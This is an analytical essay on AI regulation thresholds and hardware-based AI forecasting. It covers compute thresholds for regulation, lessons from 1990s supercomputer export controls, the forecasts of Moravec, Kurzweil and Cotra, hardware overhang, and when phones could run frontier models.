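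The supercomputer limits show how such reviews can go wrong. In 1999 the government chose new limits of 6,500 and 12,300 MTOPS. GAO noticed that these roughly matched the ratings of the four- and eight-processor Intel computers (6,250 and 12,251 MTOPS) that manufacturers expected to sell by the following July. The president's report to Congress explained why the computers would be hard to control and why exports mattered to the industry, but it omitted the legally required assessment of what foreign militaries could do with them.

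For AI, raising the threshold keeps the number of regulated models manageable but exempts increasingly capable ones. Suppose a government starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and raises the threshold 4.6-fold a year to follow the largest runs, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 2.8 a year. After two years, the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but a developer needs only 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a model that initially required 10²⁶. To keep covering models of that ability, the government would have had to lower the threshold.

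A threshold could instead move automatically with the frontier. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), which did not represent the main panel's views, called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and preferred an index. An AI rule might cover every model trained with more than a tenth of the computation used in the largest training run. In Epoch AI's median scenario, that would apply to 11 new models in 2030, which one agency could plausibly examine. But the agency would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret. Developers also could not be sure during training whether the rule would apply to them, because that would depend on their competitors' runs. And the rule would stop covering models as larger ones appeared, even if the older models were still just as dangerous.

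Governments can also regulate large clusters and companies and leave consumer devices alone. Biden's order required reports on clusters with fast internal networks that were capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, or 600,000 RTX 4090s. By the test of the 1990s, such a cluster is as controllable as an early Cray, since it is easy to find, needs a great deal of electricity, and is something only a few companies can afford.

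The main objection is that people can train models without a cluster or use models that were trained on one. Volunteers have trained models over the internet, though the 330 contributors in the *Agora* run performed only about 1/3,800 of 10²⁶ FLOP. A small company can also distill a strong model from a larger one. In the early 2000s, American policymakers considered restricting exports of network equipment to prevent clustering, but other countries also sold it, and much of it was cheap. For now, the open release of models is a much bigger gap in the rules than home training.

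Finally, a government can regulate what people do with computers and models, whatever their size. The AI Act does this for uses such as screening job applicants. Such rules do not go out of date when a new graphics card appears, and they do not restrict ordinary owners, but they are much harder to enforce on private machines. Early supercomputer licenses could require round-the-clock surveillance and software that recorded the machine's activity, which was feasible for a few dozen Crays. Later, American officials visited exported computers, but GAO observed that a visit confirmed a computer's location but not how its owner used it. China allowed no such visits until 1998, and by January 2002 about 700 inspections were overdue.

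Nobody could inspect hundreds of millions of home computers that way. Rules on use can deter a company with a reputation and assets to lose, but they do little against someone who runs a downloaded model in private and intends to break the law. A threshold for large developers, with a yearly review and the power to designate smaller models based on their abilities, at least gives officials a chance to have a dangerous model tested while one company still controls it.

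## How should forecasts based on hardware trends account for the spread?

Since at least the 1970s, researchers have used the falling price of computing to predict when AI will arrive. They estimate how much computing the AI needs and extend a trend until some buyer can afford that much. The predicted date depends heavily on which buyer they choose. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, but gaming cards did so only in 2022.

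### Moravec and the $1,000 brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's. He noted that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement. The human retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put it at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He also allowed one byte of memory for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections.

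Moravec expected supercomputers to be powerful enough to imitate a person within a decade, but he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine for that when millions of real people were available. He expected human-like machines to make economic sense in the 2020s, when their "brains" would cost about $1,000. He noted that computers had improved 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the machines AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS because their budgets shrank and more groups shared the money.

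Moravec (2004) described in *Robot Predictions Evolution* how he came to base his forecast on a cheaper machine as he gave up hope of a large AI project.

| Time of forecast | Operations per second needed | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, costing a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
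| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

The estimate of the brain's computation rose a hundredfold, but the assumed price of the machine fell by a factor of more than a million, so the choice of buyer delayed the forecast date more than the higher estimate did.

Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one any researcher could use. If it was the typical one, a government could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered with a simple model in which the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with $100,000 workstations would produce human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with $10 million supercomputers would have enough computing in year 14, though the result would take several more years to become affordable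 to most people. He preferred the first plan because he doubted ten people could do enough trial and error. Hanson replied that the model still needed a formula for how discoveries depend on both researchers and machines.

Moravec's price curve was roughly right for speed. Nvidia's RTX 4090 exceeds 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, counting each operation as one instruction. It cost about $1,600 in 2022, or roughly $900 in 1998 dollars, though a buyer also needs the rest of the computer. Moravec was much too optimistic about memory, because he expected it to keep pace with speed. He estimated that matching a human brain would take 100,000 GB, and the newer RTX 5090 has 32 GB.

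Moravec's forecast of spending was wrong too. Companies now spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train one model, rather than waiting for $1,000 machines. They can recover the money because they can copy the model as often as they like. Moravec foresaw this kind of copying when he described factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's, that would learn and pass the results on to every robot. But he did not apply it to his argument about what a supercomputer was worth. Training also takes far more computing than he allowed for. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 32,000 years.

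### Kurzweil's computing per $1,000

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also followed the buyer with $1,000, but he expected progress to accelerate. In 2001 Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second: 100 billion neurons, with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He fitted this formula to twentieth-century machines, where y is the year:

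calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula, whose exponent itself grows exponentially, implies that computing per dollar was growing 1.8-fold a year in 2001 and would be growing 2.1-fold a year by 2023. $1,000 would buy the capacity of one brain by 2023 and of 10 billion brains by 2049.

The acceleration Kurzweil predicted did not happen. According to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), his own later data put the 2023 figure about a hundredfold below his prediction. Computers would close that gap in six years at the growth he expected, but would take 12 to 15 years at the 35% to 49% a year that Epoch AI has measured for AI chips. At that slower rate, a $1,000 computer would match the human brain between 2035 and 2038.

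Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was much more accurate. He expected them to reach brain capacity by 2010, and IBM's Sequoia reached a peak of 20 petaflop/s in 2012. A laboratory can make up for slow progress in chips by buying more of them, which someone with $1,000 cannot do.

The same difference affects his best-known prediction, a "singularity" in 2045, when machine intelligence would transform human life. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation from his 2005 book. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then do 10²⁶ calculations per second, about as many as all human brains together. By the mid-2040s, each year's new machines would do a billion times as many. AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil does not explain why a billion times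 is the right threshold, and that he compares the machines made in one year with all the brains in existence.

The world could still get close to the figure for the early 2030s. If the total capacity of AI chips in data centers keeps growing 2.6-fold a year from 4 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second at the end of 2025, the chips added in a single year will reach 10²⁶ in about 2034. Price-performance fell far behind Kurzweil's curve, but spending ran ahead of it. Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centers alone to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, but doubts that such growth can last unless the economy is transformed. The computing capacity the world can buy may therefore stay nearly on schedule while the capacity one person can buy falls more than a decade behind.

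### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020), a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, instead tried to predict when the richest developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms, using several biological comparisons, including the computation a brain does in a lifetime and the computation all animal brains did during evolution. She then projected the price of computing, how much a developer would spend, and how much better algorithms would reduce the computation needed.

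In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, about some of the same trends. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts their answers into Cotra's model. The last column of this table uses the price-performance growth above and a newer estimate of algorithmic progress from Epoch AI.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters | What happened |
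|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years from 2025 | 8.4 years | Too early to judge |
| Price of computing halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 to 2.3 years |
| Computation needed halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years, for image recognition | About 8 months |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2050 | About 2090 | – |

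The 2090 date is not what the superforecasters themselves believed. They gave transformative AI less than a 4% chance by 2070.

To forecast spending, many superforecasters started from the cost of existing training runs and added a modest increase. Cotra asked how much money the largest companies had and how much they would risk for a transformative product, with an upper limit of 1% of the largest economy's output. Her method worked much better. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, well over twice what the superforecasters expected for the largest run by 2024.

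A 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that Cotra was close on spending and price-performance but far off on algorithms. She expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but the actual rate was about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of how quickly the computation needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program, had fallen, and she lowered that rate because she thought progress on a broad task would be slower. Progress at the frontier was faster than on that old, fairly easy task. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

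Effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold, a 230-fold difference over five years. About three quarters of the error in the growth rate, measured in logarithms, came from algorithms. Some of the rest came from longer training runs, which the model left out. Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040 in 2022. A later model by Tom Davidson, which builds on hers, gives 2030 when updated with the measured trends.

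Cotra chose the right curve for her question, since large developers did build the most capable models first. But her median date doesn't estimate when anyone else would have them.

### The hardware overhang

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines an overhang as a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist when someone develops the software. People could then run many copies of the first such system almost immediately. If someone develops the software while suitable hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a time.

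People also use "compute overhang" to mean other things. *Taboo "compute overhang"* recommends avoiding the term or defining it each time, and suggests that the best definition is how much developers could quickly enlarge the biggest training runs. The definition matters because idle gaming PCs might run many copies of a finished model but still be of little use for a larger training run.

A developer that has just trained a powerful model has its own compute overhang. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) estimates that the training hardware could run about a million copies of a human-level language model at once. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token and generating text takes about two, so a cluster can generate roughly three times as many tokens per second as it can train on. If it trained on 30 trillion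 tokens in 90 days, it could generate nearly 12 million tokens per second, enough for about 1.2 million copies at ten tokens per second each. This result doesn't depend on the model's size, which affects training and generation equally. The true number would be lower, because generating text depends more on how quickly chips can read memory.

Those copies could do AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can fully automate this research, there could be orders of magnitude more automated researchers than leading human ones. They could improve the software on existing chips without waiting for new factories. This is the most worrying kind of overhang, and it requires only one company's machines.

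How much further the overhang extends depends on who owns the other computers. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 were only about 3% of the combined 8-bit capacity of consumer devices and AI chips in data centers. If OpenAI had made the discovery, it could have used those chips the same day. It would have had to rent other companies' chips, most of which were probably busy with other customers' work. Phones and PCs had more than half of the total capacity and were idle most of the time, but OpenAI would have needed their owners' consent to use them.

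Consumer devices add to the overhang only if the model fits on one device and people can get its weights. Suppose the model needs a gaming card with 24 GB or more, and one in twenty of the world's 200 million PCs with graphics cards has one. Ten million people could then run it within days of its release. Together they would run more copies than the training cluster could, but nobody could direct all those copies at one task. If the model needs a whole server, those ten million cards are nearly useless, because home internet connections are too slow to join them into one fast machine.

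AlexNet is a small example of an overhang in consumer hardware. It needed only two gaming cards. Gamers had already bought millions of such cards by 2012, and other laboratories could copy the method with cards from a shop.

Some people argue for developing AI quickly because of the overhang. If the best AI always needs a large part of the world's computers, they say, no backlog of hardware can build up and progress will be gradual. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, replies that intelligence probably has thresholds. For instance, the gradual change from chimpanzee to human brains had abrupt consequences. Chip ownership also weakens the argument, because five leading developers together used less than half of the running AI chips at the end of 2025. Much of the backlog therefore existed despite the race. The race has also funded many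 of the chips that a future discovery could run on.

### A procedure for forecasting

A forecast that takes the spread into account could follow these steps.

1. **Name the actor.** A forecast for "AI" should specify whether it means the richest developer, a university, the owner of a gaming PC or the typical adult. Moravec's model gave dates six years apart for two of these even though both used the same price curve.

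2. **Model the frontier as price-performance times spending, and give each its own limit.** For training runs, multiply by their length as well. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have become 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, but runs of more than about nine months are probably a poor use of money, because later chips and algorithms would overtake them. Developers may reach that limit around 2027. If the computation in the largest run has been growing 4.6-fold a year, it would then grow only 3.3-fold unless they buy chips faster.

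3. **Model consumer devices separately.** Use the device that the named actor owns, which may be several years old, and include memory as well as speed.

4. **Add the hardware, adoption and capability lags as ranges, and count each only once.** The gap of 6 to 12 months for gaming cards, for example, already includes the hardware lag but not the adoption lag.

5. **Let data centers and consumers compete for supply.** A scenario in which AI companies triple their chips every year should not also assume that phone makers can buy memory at the prices of 2024.

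6. **Treat owned devices and services separately.** A service can reach everyone with a browser on the day it opens, but the company can also withdraw it.

Extrapolating the lag between two groups is riskier than modeling the groups themselves. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the shrinking gap between open-weight and closed models until it reached zero. On the predicted date, the best open-weight models were still some months behind. Continuing the same line past zero would also put open-weight models ahead, by more every month. Some open-weight models learn from the outputs of stronger models, which makes it hard to keep narrowing the gap at the same pace as they get close.

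### When will half of adults own a device that can run today's frontier?

Half of the world's adults is about 3 billion people. Nearly all of them would have to use a phone, since the 1.4 billion PCs in the earlier estimate are only one for every four adults. About 4.8 billion people go online with their own device, so to reach 3 billion of them, the model has to run on phones slightly worse than the typical one. We can assume that such a phone has 4 GB of memory and that an app can use half of it, as on the iPhone 11 Pro that Chen tested.

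The model must be as good as the best public models of December 2026. Within 6 to 12 months, a gaming card should be able to run a model that matches them on common tests. Pateder, in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, expects small models to take another 6 to 12 months to match larger ones in real work. The central estimate for the total is 18 months. By then the model and its working data would take up about 26 GB, so they would still have to shrink 13-fold to fit in 2 GB.

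How quickly models of a given capability will shrink is uncertain. The central estimate of threefold a year is Epoch AI's figure for the fall in the computation needed for training, so it is only a rough guide to memory. Tunguz calculates that the parameters needed to match GPT-4o on a coding test fell much faster, by 450-fold in 23 months, or about 24-fold a year. But that calculation relies on a single test and on an estimate of GPT-4o's size, which OpenAI has never published.

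With steady device growth, the memory in people's phones increases 10% a year. In the shortage case, new phones have 10% less memory each year through 2028, then 10% more each year. People would still be using the phones with less memory for years afterwards, so the calculation keeps memory at 4 GB until the end of 2031. The lag formula for AI gives these dates, with memory in place of speed:

| Assumptions | Steady device growth | Shortage to 2028 |
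|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | mid-2030 | late 2030 |
| Runs on a gaming card after only 6 months | mid-2029 | late 2029 |
| Memory needed falls 24-fold a year | early 2029 | early 2029 |
| Memory needed falls 1.5-fold a year | early 2033 | early 2034 |
| Apps can use only 1 GB | early 2031 | mid-2031 |
| Models this good never need less than 6 GB | mid-2038 | mid-2043 |

The forecast date depends most on how far developers can shrink a model without making it worse. In the central case, the memory shortage delays the date by only about four months, because most of the progress comes from software. If models stop shrinking at 6 GB, people have to wait for phones with three times as much memory, and the shortage delays the date by five years. That delay would be shorter if memory became cheap enough after 2028 for phone makers to catch up.

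Such a limit is quite plausible, because small models are already weak on facts and today's frontier models know a great deal. A phone could look up many of those facts online, but then it would not be doing the whole job itself. The chance that half of adults will own a suitable device by the end of 2030 is therefore probably well below 50%, although the central estimates point to that year.

"Able to run" is also a generous standard. Many cheap phones read about 17 GB per second from memory, so a 2 GB model could generate at most about eight tokens a second. A hard question that takes 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take at least 40 minutes, and the phone would slow down as it heated up.

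The answer depends on which users the forecast is about. If the typical adult in a rich country has a phone with 8 GB, the central estimate becomes late 2029. For the first owners of a suitable gaming card, it is mid-2028. About three quarters of the world's people are online and could use a frontier model through a service today, if they can afford it and the company operates in their country.

In June 2026, Pateder predicted when an open-weight model equal to Claude Fable 5, then among the best models, would run on an ordinary MacBook Air. He assumed that open-weight models were about four months behind and that laptops would not improve at all, which he considered conservative. The method above gives a similar date, late 2028, for a laptop with 10 GB free.

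But the forecast's title goes further than its calculation supports. A model that runs on a new $1,000 laptop has not spread throughout the world, because most adults do not own a laptop. Assuming that laptops won't improve is also no longer clearly conservative, since the same money may buy less memory during the shortage. It is still a reasonable simplification for the next two or three years, when better models should matter much more than better laptops.

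### Does only the frontier matter?

Phones and gaming cards are largely irrelevant to forecasting when AI will first reach some ability. The company with the largest budget will probably get there first, and a fall in phone sales will not delay it. Moravec's 1998 forecast shows what can go wrong when a forecaster follows cheap machines instead.

The division of computing among large companies matters to forecasts. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic can expand their computing capacity faster than the world's total grows only until they use most of it. After that, quadrupling their computing each year would require the whole industry to more than double its investment annually, from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030. A forecast that extends the leading companies' recent growth would miss this limit.

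The risk of misuse depends on how many people can run a dangerous model and whether anyone can stop them, and both can differ even if the frontier reaches the same capability on the same date. In a presentation on Gundlach and colleagues' work, Thompson contrasted a world in which only big models are highly capable with one in which small models are too. In the first, a few companies dominate, and the main danger is theft, because running a stolen model costs much less than training it. In the second, developing countries and cybercriminals both get better tools.

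Adoption and economic effects depend on the price of a model that is good enough for the job. Pateder found Fable 5 clearly better than earlier models at difficult software engineering, but no better at planning a dinner or ordering a burrito bowl. For the simpler tasks, people gain more from a cheaper model than from a smarter one. Online services can provide much of this benefit without anyone buying a new device, so a forecast of economic effects should include data center capacity and prices as well as the number of phones that can run such a model.

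A customer's bargaining power with an AI provider depends on what the customer can do without it. Suppose 70% of the requests a firm sends to a provider are simple enough for a model on the firm's own computers. If the provider doubles its price, the firm can run those requests itself and pay more only for the other 30%. If its computers are too weak, or developers have stopped publishing suitable models, the firm has to pay the higher price for everything or find another provider.
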